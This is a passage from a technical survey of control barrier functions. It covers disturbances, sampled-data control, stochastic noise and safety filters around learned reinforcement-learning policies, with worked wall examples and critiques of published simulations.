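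A controller can also reduce ρ. Suppose that the disturbance d enters through the actuators, so that x' = f + g(u + d), and that k is a controller that meets the barrier condition without it. Add a push in the direction that raises h:

u = k + (1/ε)(L_g h)ᵀ

Writing ℓ for ‖L_g h‖ and completing the square gives

h' ≥ −α(h) + ℓ²/ε − ℓδ ≥ −α(h) − εδ²/4

The extra term bounds the loss by a value that doesn't depend on ℓ, and a smaller ε lowers this bound. Without the term, the loss can reach ℓδ, which is large wherever the actuators strongly affect h.

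Setting ε = 10 adds a constant velocity of 0.1 away from the wall, which cancels the draught. If the draught doubles, the point settles at −0.1, the worst case the bound allows. With no draught, it stops at +0.1 and never uses the part of the safe set between there and the wall. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) reduces this waste by letting ε vary with h, so the push can be strong at the boundary and weak far from it. With ε = 10e^x, for example, the push is 0.1 at the wall and 0.014 at x = 2. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to disturbances in a humanoid's control inputs.

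When the input is a force, the disturbance acts on the acceleration, one derivative further from x. For the accelerating point with high-order gains γ₁ and γ₂, an unmodelled acceleration of up to δ lets ψ fall to −δ/γ₂, which in turn lets x fall to −δ/(γ₁γ₂). With both gains equal to 1 and δ = 0.1, x can again fall to −0.1.

The enlargement is bounded in h, but not necessarily in distance. If h keeps getting flatter far away, as h = −ye^(−x) does in the half-plane example, a small drop in h can correspond to an arbitrarily large distance outside C. A weak CBF, whose condition fails at points outside C arbitrarily close to it, gives no such bound on h in general.

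In *A Robust, Multiple Control Barrier Function Framework for Input Constrained Systems*, Shaw Cortez, Tan and Dimarogonas impose the barrier condition only in a band −b ≤ h ≤ a around the boundary. A larger b lets the system recover from larger disturbances but may require stronger actuators. A smaller a lets the policy run unmodified until closer to the boundary, but may make the filter more sensitive to measurement noise. Outside C, they require only that h never decrease, provided the motion cannot stall there. This is enough to recover from a single brief disturbance, but under a persistent one the filter has to raise h at least as fast as the disturbance lowers it.

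### Keeping the original set

Keeping the state in an enlarged set is not enough if the boundary is a real wall. When a bound δ on the disturbance is known, the designer can require h' ≥ −α(h) + ℓδ, so that the ordinary condition still holds under the worst disturbance. For the wall with γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives u ≥ −x + 0.1, the same filter as if the wall stood at x = 0.1. In general, the hard part is finding a set where some input always satisfies the stronger condition. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses the version of the problem in which the state must remain in its original constraint set for every disturbance signal from a known compact set.

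Wang and colleagues try to do without the bound. They keep the zeroing condition and add a term that becomes infinite at the boundary:

h' ≥ −α(h) + β(1/h)

where β is a second gain function. They call this reciprocal resistance. Where an ordinary reciprocal barrier only limits the speed of approach, the resistance term requires h to increase near the boundary, at a rate that grows without limit. Any bounded push must lose to it at some positive h.

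Their scalar model makes this precise. With linear gains the worst case is z' = −αz + β/z − w, where w is the size of the push, and the motion stops at

z₁ = (√(w² + 4αβ) − w)/(2α)

which is positive for every w. For the wall with α = 1 and β = 0.01, the point rests at 0.1 in calm air, at 0.062 in the draught and at 0.0099 against a push of 1. The input at rest is never larger than the push it has to balance. It becomes large only if the point starts very close to the wall: at x = 0.0001 the filter demands an outward velocity of 100.

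The theorem needs no disturbance bound, but it needs a great deal of control authority. Near the boundary, some input must be able to raise h arbitrarily fast, so L_g h can't vanish there. The disc h = 1 − p² − v² with acceleration as the input doesn't meet this condition even inside C, because no input can raise h while the point is at rest. Using 1/(h + σ) to remove the singularity makes a disturbance bound necessary again. With β = 0.01, σ must be below 0.1 for a push of 0.1 and below 0.01 for a push of 1.

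They ran two simulations. The first uses the system x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = u + w with h = x₁ − x₂, gains α = 1 and β = 2, and a nominal controller that steers toward the state (1, 0). The disturbance w = 3 sin(t) drove the system out of the safe set under the plain zeroing and reciprocal filters, but the resistance filter kept every plotted trajectory inside. However, without a disturbance, the resistance balances at h = √2, about 1.41, and the target has h = 1, so the filter prevents the system from settling at the target. A smaller β would let it settle there.

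The second simulation tests cruise control behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, with a desired speed of 20 m/s and a minimum gap of 80 metres. The disturbance is sin(t) − 0.5 sin(2t), the gains are α₁ = α₂ = 1 and β = 0.01, and the wheel force can't exceed 0.3 times the car's weight. Three filters kept the gap: the resistance filter, a robust filter from 2018, and a version of the resistance filter that subtracts an online estimate of the disturbance. The last came closest to the allowed limit. An estimate-based filter without the resistance term violated the constraint, but Wang and colleagues ran it without the error margin that its theory requires. Its designers already knew that the estimate alone isn't enough, and the result confirms this. The test was also mild for the actuators, because the disturbance peaks at about 1.3 m/s², less than half of what the brakes could deliver.

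### Two limits instead of one

Moon and colleagues accept that a system will sometimes cross its first limit, for instance when another car cuts in, and put the infinite term at a second limit further out. For a quantity H with a desirable limit b and a catastrophic one a < b, they rescale to

s = (H − b)/(b − a)

so that s = 0 is the first limit and s = −1 the last. The constraint is s' ≥ −β(s/(s + 1)). For s ≥ 0 the fraction behaves like any gain function, so the set s ≥ 0 is forward invariant as under a zeroing barrier. As s approaches −1 the fraction goes to minus infinity and the required recovery speed to plus infinity.

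The proof that the state never reaches the last limit assumes an exact model. If β is unbounded, the conclusion still holds under a bounded push, for the same reason as with reciprocal resistance. Suppose the first limit is at x = 0 and the last is a wall at x = −1. With β(r) = r, a steady push δ brings the point to rest at −δ/(1 + δ), which is always short of the wall.

The table compares resting positions for the designs with α(h) = h, or its counterpart, and γ = 1. The resistance column uses β = 0.01.

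| Push | Zeroing, linear gain | Inverse reciprocal, formula continued past 0 | Reciprocal resistance | Two limits, wall at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.46 | 0.062 | −0.091 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.0099 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −10 | −2.2 | 0.001 | −0.91 |

In calm air, the two-limit design loses none of the safe set at the boundary, whereas resistance always loses a strip there. But the two-limit design slows the approach, because the permitted speed x/(x + 1) is below 1 at every distance. The filter therefore overrides the policy from the start.

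Moon and colleagues include no disturbances in their simulations, but use an unsafe starting position to represent one. In the first-order runs, the nominal controller steers towards the origin, which lies behind the wall at 1 metre. Its gain is 0.5 per second, and the barrier gain is 3 per second. From 2, 5, 7 and 10 metres, both the ordinary zeroing filter and the new two-limit filter bring the point to the 3-metre mark. The two-limit filter's only advantage is a faster return from 2 metres.

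In the second-order runs, where the ordinary filter hit the wall, the benefit is real but the reported accelerations need care. For starts at 25 m/s towards the wall, with ω = 2, Moon and colleagues list these peaks:

| Damping ζ | From 5 metres | From 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 m/s² | 3,400 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 5,500 m/s² | 4,500 m/s² |

The lighter damping returns the point to safety sooner, with some oscillation. But the listed peak of 3,400 m/s² is far below the roughly 300,000 m/s² that the constraint requires in that run, and with ζ = 0.5 it requires about 400 million m/s² from 2 metres. (Elsewhere the paper gives the maximum as around 10⁻⁸ m/s², presumably a misprint for 10⁸.) The listed peaks probably leave out the spike because it lasts only a fraction of the simulations' one-millisecond time step.

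### Holding the input between samples

A computer measures the state, solves for an input and applies it unchanged (a zero-order hold) until the next measurement, T seconds later. The input satisfies the barrier condition at the moment of measurement but may violate it soon afterwards, while h keeps changing.

In the wall example with γ = 20, no draught and T = 0.1, the zeroing filter allows u ≥ −1 at x = 0.05, so the policy's input of u = −1 passes unchanged. A tenth of a second later the point is at x = −0.05. There the filter raises the input to u = +1, which returns the point to x = 0.05. This cycle repeats indefinitely, even though every input satisfies the condition at the moment it is computed.

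Below x = 1/γ, each step multiplies x by 1 − γT. If γT ≤ 1, the factor isn't negative and the point never crosses. Here γT = 2, so the filter needs either T ≤ 0.05 or γ ≤ 10. The inverse reciprocal filter with the same γ of 20 passes this test comfortably because its cubic rule starts to slow the point at x = 0.37, which leaves several samples to spare, and not because B is infinite anywhere.

For general systems the drift and L_g h also change between samples, and the usual repair is a margin ν in the condition at each sampled state:

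h' ≥ −α(h) + ν

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares four margins by the size of ν and by the resulting shrinkage. The shrinkage is the largest h at which the condition forbids any further approach to the boundary.

The existing one, ν₀, starts from the observation that L_f h, L_g h and α(h) can each change by at most a Lipschitz constant times the distance travelled. If l₂ is the constant for the first two together, with the largest input, l₁ is l₂ plus the constant for α(h), and Δ is the highest speed of the state, then

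ν₀ = (l₁Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1)

The exponential bound on distance is looser than necessary. The state moves at a speed of at most Δ, so it can't travel further than ΔT, which gives ν₁ = l₁ΔT. A third margin, ν₂, is the largest change in the condition over all states the system can reach within one step, so it doesn't need the Lipschitz constants.

The fourth abandons the attempt to keep the barrier condition true between samples and asks only that h stay positive. Let η be a bound on how sharply h can curve downwards, so that h'' ≥ −η, and choose a number c between 0 and 1. The condition is

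h' ≥ −(c/T)h + ½Tη

At a time τ into the step, with h, h' and η taken at the last sample, this gives

h(τ) ≥ h + h'τ − ½ητ² ≥ (1 − cτ/T)h + ½ητ(T − τ) ≥ 0

so h is nonnegative throughout the step. Breeden and colleagues prove that ν₃ = ½Tη is never more than half of ν₁. The shrinkage is proportional to T² instead of T, so a tenfold faster computer reduces it a hundredfold.

In the wall example, x changes at a constant rate while the input is held, so η = 0 and the fourth condition becomes u ≥ −(c/T)x. This is the rule γT ≤ 1 again, and it doesn't shrink the safe set. By contrast, for γ = 20, T = 0.1 and a top speed of 1, the condition that uses ν₁ has ν₁ = 2 and excludes the 0.1 of the safe set nearest the wall.

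Breeden and colleagues computed the margins for a unicycle that must avoid a disc of radius 10 and for a spacecraft that must not point an instrument at the sun. The shrinkage figures are the lowest that any permitted gain function could achieve.

| Margin | Unicycle, ν at T = 0.1 | Unicycle, shrinkage at T = 0.1 | Unicycle, shrinkage at T = 0.01 | Spacecraft, ν at T = 0.1 | Spacecraft, shrinkage at T = 0.1 | Spacecraft, shrinkage at T = 0.01 |
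|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν₀ | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| ν₁ | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| ν₂ | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
| ν₃ | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The figure of 10⁵⁰ is so large because the exponent l₂T is over 100 for the unicycle. These margins are global, meaning that each is a single number for the whole safe set. Breeden and colleagues also tested local versions, recomputed at each state. At T = 0.1 the unicycle turned away from its target under ν₀ and under both the global and local versions of ν₁. The spacecraft diverged from its target under the global versions of the first three margins. When a second obstacle left a corridor 0.3 wide, the unicycle got through only under ν₃, with either the global or the local version.

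A margin is useful only if some allowed input can satisfy the stricter condition. For ν₃, Breeden and colleagues prove that such an input exists for all small enough T if the inputs can always satisfy the original condition with a fixed amount to spare. This assumption is close to the requirement for a strict CBF.

### Two other treatments of sampling

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, treat the held input as a disturbance. The controller acts on the last sampled state instead of the current one, and the two differ by at most the top speed times the sampling period T. Input-to-state safety then implies that any tolerated violation can be met with a short enough sampling period. The bound is conservative. For the wall with γ = 20 and T = 0.05, it allows a violation of 0.05, but the point never crosses the wall. *Power System CBFs* (2026)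 proves a similar bound for barriers of higher relative degree, with the safe set enlarged in proportion to the sampling period.

To prevent any violation, Bahati and colleagues add the same term (1/ε)(L_g h)ᵀ as before and show that C is invariant if T is short enough. In the failing example, adding a velocity of 0.5 would keep the point in the safe set but halve its approach speed everywhere. The theorem requires L_g h to stay away from zero on the whole boundary, which rules out many compact safe sets when the input is a force.

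The constants in the permitted T are hard to find and the result is pessimistic, so Bahati and colleagues also propose monitoring the barrier condition continuously and recomputing the input only when the condition is about to fail. They prove a minimum time between updates, which rules out infinitely many updates in a finite period. In their cruise-control simulation, with the lead car at 13.89 m/s, the following car violated the constraint when sampling was slow but not when it was fast. The constraint leaves a wide margin, since h = D − 1.8v² requires a gap of nearly 350 metres at the lead car's speed.

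Another approach predicts h at the next sample. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, require

h(next) ≥ h(now) − κ(h(now)) + δ

where κ is a gain function with |κ(r)| ≤ |r| and δ is now a buffer. If the state moves at speed M at most and the gradient of h has size G at most, a buffer of GMT guarantees that h doesn't dip below zero between samples. The method needs no derivatives of h, and relative degree ceases to be an obstacle, because over a whole step even a force has some effect on position. For the accelerating point the predicted position is x + Tv + ½T²u.

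But that effect is small. With T = 0.1, correcting a predicted shortfall of 0.01 takes 2 units of acceleration. The definition requires a suitable input at every state, and with limited brakes the plain distance to the wall doesn't qualify, for the same reason as in continuous time. In the paper's first simulation, a point starts 10 units from its limit at a speed of 2, with T = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and stays within the limit. The theorem would have required a buffer of at least 0.2, so this run illustrates the method but doesn't test the guarantee. In a second simulation, the method keeps a robot from rolling over on uneven ground. The constraint there depends on the commanded speed and turning rate, which an ordinary CBF cannot express directly.

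*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) takes a middle course by using a second-order expansion in T of the last function in a high-order barrier. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) instead check the condition over the set of states reachable within one step, enlarged to account for uncertainty in the measured state. If no input satisfies the condition throughout that set, the system uses its backup manoeuvre. They also handle a known delay between command and action, and argue that designing for the actual delay reduces performance less than guarding against every delay up to some maximum.

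### Disturbance and sampling together

A larger gain γ reduces the depth δ/γ to which a push can carry the point, but sampling requires γ ≤ 1/T. The smallest depth the linear zeroing filter can achieve at the wall is therefore δT, which is 0.01 for the draught with T = 0.1.

Terms that become infinite necessarily break this limit on steepness. For example, under the resistance filter with α = 1, β = 0.01 and a push of 1, a point starting from x = 1 would come to rest at 0.0099 in continuous time. With the input held over steps of T = 0.1, it is at 0.075 after six steps and at −0.019 after seven. Past the boundary the term β/x changes sign, so between x = −0.1 and x = 0 the filter permits motion away from the safe set. The two-limit constraint has the same problem. In the runs from 2 metres, the point is still moving at more than 10 m/s a centimetre from the wall, so it would hit the wall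 if the controller updated its command once a millisecond.

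## Random noise

A large enough margin can absorb a disturbance of known maximum size. Random noise usually has no maximum: a gust, or the random exploration of a policy in training, can be arbitrarily strong, although strong kicks are rare. Engineers usually model it with a stochastic differential equation:

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + σ(x)dW

Over a short time dt, the state moves as before, plus a random displacement σ(x)dW. W is Brownian motion, whose change over a time dt is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, independent of its earlier changes. In the wall example, dx = u dt + c dW, where c is the strength of the noise.

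Kicks of this kind change the average of a curved function even if they average to zero themselves. Suppose the point is at x = 0.1 and a kick moves it by 0.01 in either direction with equal chance. The average of x is still 0.1, but 1/x becomes either 9.09 or 11.11, so its average rises from 10 to 10.1. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for such equations, includes this effect. The average rate of change of h is

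μ = L_f h + L_g h u + ½ tr(σᵀ∇²h σ)

where ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives of h. The last term is positive if h curves upwards in the directions of the noise and negative if it curves downwards. Along a trajectory dh = μ dt + s dW, where s is the size of ∇h·σ. For h = x there is no curvature, so μ = u and s = c. For B = 1/x the extra term is c²/x³.

### Clark's two theorems

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) put these average rates into both barrier conditions. The reciprocal condition then required the average rate of B to be at most α₃(h), and the zeroing condition required μ ≥ −h. The paper stated that either condition keeps the state in C for all time with probability 1.

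Three years later, So and colleagues, including Clark, disproved the zeroing half. Suppose only noise moves the point, so that dx = dW, and take h = x. Then μ = 0, and the condition 0 ≥ −x holds throughout the safe set. But a point that starts at x = 1 has a 32% chance of leaving the safe set by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, and it is certain to leave eventually.

Filtering the input does not help, because with h = x the noise doesn't appear in the zeroing condition and the filter still returns −γx near the wall. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) solves the resulting equation, dx = −γx dt + c dW. The position approaches a normal distribution centred on the wall, so the point controlled by the learned policy eventually spends half its time on the unsafe side. The standard deviation is c/√(2γ), which is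 about 0.07 when γ = 1 and c = 0.1.

The flaw in Clark's proof is an induction over crossing times. The proof fixes a level θ, lists the times when h crosses it upwards or downwards, and shows that h stays above a certain comparison process on every interval between crossings. This covers all time only if the crossing times go to infinity, which they don't for Brownian motion. At any fixed time after the path first reaches θ, however short the wait, the path is below θ with probability ½. The chance of an immediate downward crossing is therefore at least ½, and by Blumenthal's 0–1 law it must be 0 or 1, so it is 1. The same argument applies to every later crossing, so infinitely many crossings happen at the same instant and the induction doesn't cover any time after it.

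So and colleagues list five papers that had relied on the zeroing theorem.

### Why the reciprocal theorem survives

Clark's proof for reciprocal barriers used the same induction. Unable to repair that argument or find a counterexample, So and colleagues proved the theorem another way.

Let B₀ be the starting value of B. While B is above B₀, the barrier condition limits its average growth rate to a constant b, as in the noise-free proof. The movements of B below B₀ are harder to handle because B may cross that level infinitely often. Tanaka's formula bounds their total contribution by half the "local time" of B at B₀, a measure of how long B lingers at that level. The local time is finite, so for any small δ there is an M that half the local time exceeds with probability below δ/2. Otherwise, up to time t,

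B ≤ B₀ + M + bt + (the noise accumulated while B was above B₀)

By Doob's inequality, the probability that the right-hand side ever exceeds a level K is also below δ/2 if K is large enough. The probability that B becomes infinite by time t is then less than δ for every δ > 0, so it is zero.

A weaker condition is enough. Nishimura and Hoshino allow B to grow at an average rate of up to γB, which becomes infinite at the boundary. The average of e^(−γt)B then never rises, so the chance that B reaches K by time T is at most e^(γT)B₀/K, and this goes to zero as K grows. (They also require each set {h ≥ L} with L > 0 to be compact, so that the state can't run off to infinity.)

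In *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, Clark (2025) agreed that the zeroing theorem is incorrect and gave a corrected proof of the reciprocal one. The reciprocal theorem is still used, for example in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026).

### The corrected zeroing condition

A zeroing condition that does give probability 1 follows from applying Itô's lemma to B = 1/h. The average rate of B is

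−μ/h² + s²/h³

Requiring this to be at most α₃(h) and multiplying by −h² gives

μ ≥ s²/h − h²α₃(h)

Without noise, this is the translation between the two barriers derived earlier. The noise adds s²/h, which becomes infinite at the boundary unless s shrinks there. For the wall with α₃(h) = γh, the condition is

u ≥ c²/x − γx³

With c = 0.1 and γ = 1, the filter lets the point approach the wall only while x is above 0.32. Closer in, it requires the point to move away from the wall, at a speed of 0.1 at x = 0.1, 1 at x = 0.01 and 10 at x = 0.001. Without noise, the infinite value of B cancelled out of the filter and the input stayed bounded, but here an infinite term remains, even when the condition is written in terms of h.

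The corrected condition also no longer drives the state back towards the safe set after it leaves, as a zeroing barrier normally does, because c²/x changes sign past the boundary, just as the resistance term β/x does. Nishimura and Hoshino expected any zeroing barrier that gives safety with probability 1 to lose this property, because the control law generally has to become infinite at the boundary.

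The exception is noise that vanishes at the boundary. If dx = u dt + cx dW, then s²/h = c²x, which goes to zero there, so a bounded input is enough.

### How fast the push must grow

An infinite push at the boundary is necessary when the noise stays strong there, but it isn't sufficient. So and colleagues consider a drift and noise with

μ/s² = γh^(−p)

If p < 1 and s stays above some positive value, h reaches zero with positive probability. If p > 1, or if p = 1 and γ ≥ ½, h never reaches zero. For example, with s = 1 and μ = 1/√h, the drift μ grows without bound as h approaches zero, but a point starting at x = 1 still has about a 9% chance of reaching the boundary, and one starting at x = 0.1 has a 64% chance.

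The proof rescales h to a new variable S(h) that has no drift. Its slope is

S'(h) = exp(−2∫μ/s² dh)

A driftless process can reach a finite level but not minus infinity, so h can reach zero exactly when S(0) is finite. For p = 1, the slope of S is proportional to h^(−2γ), and its integral down to zero diverges exactly when 2γ ≥ 1. For p < 1, the slope stays finite at zero, so S(0) is finite. For p > 1, the slope grows exponentially in a power of 1/h, so S(0) is minus infinity.

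Brownian motion in several dimensions gives a picture of the threshold. Its distance Y from the origin satisfies

dY = ((d − 1)/(2Y))dt + dW

where d is the number of dimensions, so p = 1 and γ = (d − 1)/2. On a line, γ is 0 and the path hits the origin. In a plane, γ is exactly ½, and the path comes arbitrarily close to the origin but never hits it. In space, γ is 1 and the path eventually wanders off for good.

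The corrected condition for B = 1/h has the coefficient 1, twice what is needed. The logarithmic barrier, log(1 + 1/h), requires less. The same calculation gives

μ ≥ s²(1 + 2h)/(2h(1 + h)) − (h + h²)α₃(h)

Near the boundary, the first term is close to the threshold, s²/(2h). The choice of reciprocal barrier can therefore halve the push, but the push still grows without bound as h approaches zero, whichever barrier is used.

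A state that never reaches the boundary may still come arbitrarily close to it. In a lemma, So and colleagues state that h stays above some positive value in all the safe cases, but they show in their appendix that h comes arbitrarily close to zero over time when p > 1. The same happens for p = 1 and γ = ½, as in the plane. For p = 1 and γ > ½, each path has a positive minimum, but no single positive lower bound holds for all paths. With γ = 1, the chance that h ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is 10%, and the chance that it falls to a hundredth is 1%.

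The learned policy makes this worse because it keeps sending the point back toward the wall. With the filter u ≥ c²/x − x³ and c = 0.1, the point spends about 0.002% of its time within 0.01 of the wall, where the filter requires a speed of about 1 or more. It spends a thousandth of that time where the required speed is at least 10. Over a long enough run, the required speed exceeds any limit the motor has.

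### What limited actuators leave

With a bounded input and steady noise, the only possible guarantee is a probability of staying safe, usually for a limited time. To find one for the zeroing condition with a linear gain, μ ≥ −kh, let H be the largest value of h on C. The average of e^(kt)h does not fall before the state leaves the interior. At time T it is at most e^(kT)H if the state is still inside, and it counts as zero if the state has left. So

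P(no exit by time T) ≥ (h(x₀)/H)e^(−kT)

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives this bound, although the printed exponent has H in place of k. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who proposed reciprocal resistance.) The bound is weak over long times. If the system starts at half the maximum and k = 1, it guarantees only a 0.3% chance of staying safe for 5 units of time.

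They therefore propose the stricter condition μ ≥ 0, under which h may not fall on average. With k = 0, the bound becomes h(x₀)/H for all time. This condition is the old requirement h' ≥ 0 in averaged form, and it is often impossible to meet. On a bounded safe set, h has a maximum, where its gradient is zero and the input therefore has no effect on μ. If h curves downwards there in the directions of the noise, μ is negative whatever the controller does.

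Their cruise-control simulation tests the idea without help from the bound, because h = D − τv has no maximum and the guaranteed probability is zero. A car travelling at 18 m/s starts 150 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s and tries to reach 22 m/s. The share of 20 runs that stayed safe was:

| Braking | Reciprocal condition | Condition μ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 90% | 70% |
| At most 0.5 g | 25% | 65% |

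The reciprocal condition fell short of 100% even with unlimited braking, probably because the simulation updated the input only every half millisecond. In the plotted run, it required braking of up to about 2.6 g, versus less than 0.7 g for the other condition. The drop to 25% is plausible for a rule that relies on very hard, last-moment braking, but with only 20 runs per case, the figure is a rough estimate.

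Nishimura and Hoshino's stochastic zeroing barrier gives a useful bound even if h has no maximum. In effect it applies the condition μ ≥ 0 to 1 − e^(−bh), which never exceeds 1. By Itô's lemma, this amounts to

μ ≥ ½bs²

and the probability of never leaving the safe set is then at least 1 − e^(−bh(x₀)). For the wall, the condition is u ≥ bc²/2, a constant speed away from it. If the motor's top speed is U, then b can be at most 2U/c². With U = 1 and c = 0.1, b is 200, so a point that starts at x = 0.01 stays safe for ever with probability of at least 86%, and one that starts at 0.05 with at least 99.995%.

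A point that always moves away from the wall can't do anything useful near it, so Nishimura and Hoshino also let the designer impose the condition only in a band 0 < h ≤ m. The guarantee then covers a single passage through the band, in which the state reaches h = m before the boundary with at least the stated probability. They call this "transiently safe". In their simulation with c = 0.1, a top speed of 1 and m = 0.13, all ten paths started at distance 0.06 and stayed safe. They give 0.96 as the guaranteed probability, but their listed value b = 3.0 supports only about 0.16. The actual chance of completing the passage with their control law is about 0.97.

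With a learned policy, the point makes many such passages. Suppose the filter leaves the policy's −1 unchanged outside the band and replaces it with +1 inside. The point will eventually cross the wall, but the average wait grows exponentially with the width of the band. With c = 0.1 and a start at the edge of the band, the wait is about 4 units of time for a width of 0.03, 1,600 for 0.06 and 4.9 million for 0.1. The wait is also very sensitive to the noise. If c is really 0.2, the wait for a width of 0.1 drops from 4.9 million units to about 6 units.

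Wang and colleagues extend their bound to barriers of higher relative degree by multiplying one ratio for each derivative. To prove this, they condition on the derivatives staying positive forever, as if conditioning on this future event did not bias the noise. For relative degree two, a safer bound adds the two ratios and subtracts 1. This bound is 0.80 instead of 0.81 when both ratios are 0.9, but it gives no guarantee instead of 0.25 when both are 0.5.

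Recent work sets the time horizon and the acceptable risk from the start. In discrete time, unbounded noise eventually drives the state out of any bounded safe set with probability 1, so *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) aims to keep the state safe with a chosen probability over a fixed number of steps. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) also accounts for sensor error. For a given margin η, the true state can leave the safe set only if the estimated barrier value falls to η or the estimate is wrong by at least η at some step, so the paper bounds the risk by adding the probabilities of these two events. A larger η makes the first more likely and the second less likely, so the designer can look for the η that best balances them.

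These bounds are only sufficient, so failing to find a suitable barrier doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, closes this gap for a fixed controller. The probability v(x, t) of staying inside for a time t, starting from x, solves a diffusion equation, with v = 1 at time zero and v = 0 on the boundary. The 32% and 92% above come from solving this equation for the point that only noise moves. Xue replaces the equation with inequalities, and any function that satisfies them bounds the exit probability. Conversely, if the exit probability is below the permitted level by some margin for every starting state, some polynomial satisfies the inequalities.

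The theorem requires a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction. An accelerating point with noise only in its motor does not meet the noise condition, because the noise does not change its position directly. If the system is also polynomial, a search through polynomials of increasing degree eventually finds a barrier. A neural network controller is generally not polynomial, so this search does not directly apply to it.

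## Training and running a learned policy behind a barrier filter

A neural network policy is usually much easier to filter than to verify, because the filter needs only the network's output at the current state. During training, though, the filter also determines which actions the system executes, which affects what the policy learns.

### One step of the loop

At each time step of training, the policy proposes an action k, usually with random noise added for exploration. The filter returns the nearest action u that meets the barrier condition. The system executes u and moves to a new state, and the program records the old state, the action, the reward and the new state. The learner uses batches of these records to adjust the policy. The designer has to choose whether to record k or u as the action.

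Most of the systems in this section use actor-critic methods. A critic network estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, and the learner adjusts the policy (the actor) to raise this estimate.

Recording the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. In the wall example with α(h) = h, every proposal below −0.05 at x = 0.05 leads to the same executed action, −0.05, and so to the same next state and reward. The critic's gradient with respect to the proposed action is therefore zero over this range. If the policy's outputs vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, fewer than one proposal in a thousand lies above −0.05. Almost nothing moves the policy away from −1, so it continues to depend on the filter.

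If the program records the executed action, the critic learns the value of what the system actually did. The effect on the policy then depends on where the learner evaluates the critic. One option is to evaluate it at the filtered action and differentiate through the filter. Whenever the closed-form filter intervenes, its derivative is

∂u/∂k = I − (L_g h)ᵀ L_g h/‖L_g h‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix deletes the part of the gradient that lies along the direction in which the input raises h, and keeps the rest. For the wall nothing is left, since 1 − 1 = 0. A robot sliding along the edge of an obstacle can still improve its sideways motion, but no gradient stops the policy from pushing into the obstacle.

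The learner can also evaluate the critic at the raw proposal. The gradient is then no longer zero, but the critic has no data on actions that the filter blocks. If the reward rises as the point nears the wall, the critic will probably extrapolate that trend, and the policy will learn to propose actions that push even harder toward the wall.

Designers make a policy less dependent on its filter either by copying the filter's corrections into the policy or by penalising proposed actions that need correcting. All the barrier filters in this section use zeroing barriers.

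### Learning the model error along with the policy

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) fit a second network to the sum of the filter's earlier corrections after each round of training, and add its output to the policy's. At x = 0.05 the policy outputs −1 and the filter adds 0.95, so in the next round the learner explores around −0.05, the action the system executed.

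Their filter also learns what its model leaves out. The system moves in discrete steps,

s(next) = f(s) + g(s)u + d(s)

where f and g form a rough model and d is the unknown remainder. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting functions, estimates d from recorded steps. At each state it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and σ shrinks as data accumulate. The filter applies the discrete-time zeroing condition

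h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now), with η between 0 and 1

to the worst next state within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean. Two standard deviations give 95% confidence. Cheng and colleagues use only barriers that are linear in the state, which keeps the condition linear in u.

Suppose a draught carries the point 0.01 towards the wall in each step of 0.1 time units, and η = 0.5. If the filter ignores the draught, the point settles past the wall, at x = −0.02. If the filter starts with μ = 0 and σ = 0.01, it allows for an error of 0.02 and the point settles at x = +0.02. Once the data have brought μ to −0.01 and σ close to zero, the point approaches the wall without crossing it, so the learned model recovers the strip of the safe set that the initial error allowance excluded.

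The guarantee applies in discrete time and holds with a chosen probability, provided the filter never uses its slack variable. If the slack can reach ε, the guarantee covers only the larger set h ≥ −ε/η. The stated probability is optimistic because the proof requires the confidence interval to hold at every state the system visits, whereas a band of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence only at each state individually.

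Cheng and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, with two standard learning algorithms in each. In one, the policy had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's model had a 40% error in both mass and length. The pendulum never left the safe range during training. Under the first policy it stayed at the edge of that range, as expected when a filter corrects a bad policy. Under the last policy, the filter no longer intervened.

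In the other simulation, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, and the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. No filtered run violated the limit, while almost all unfiltered trials had collisions, even late in training. The paper plots the unfiltered violations but does not give a count. One of the two algorithms failed to find a good driving policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version was still safe.

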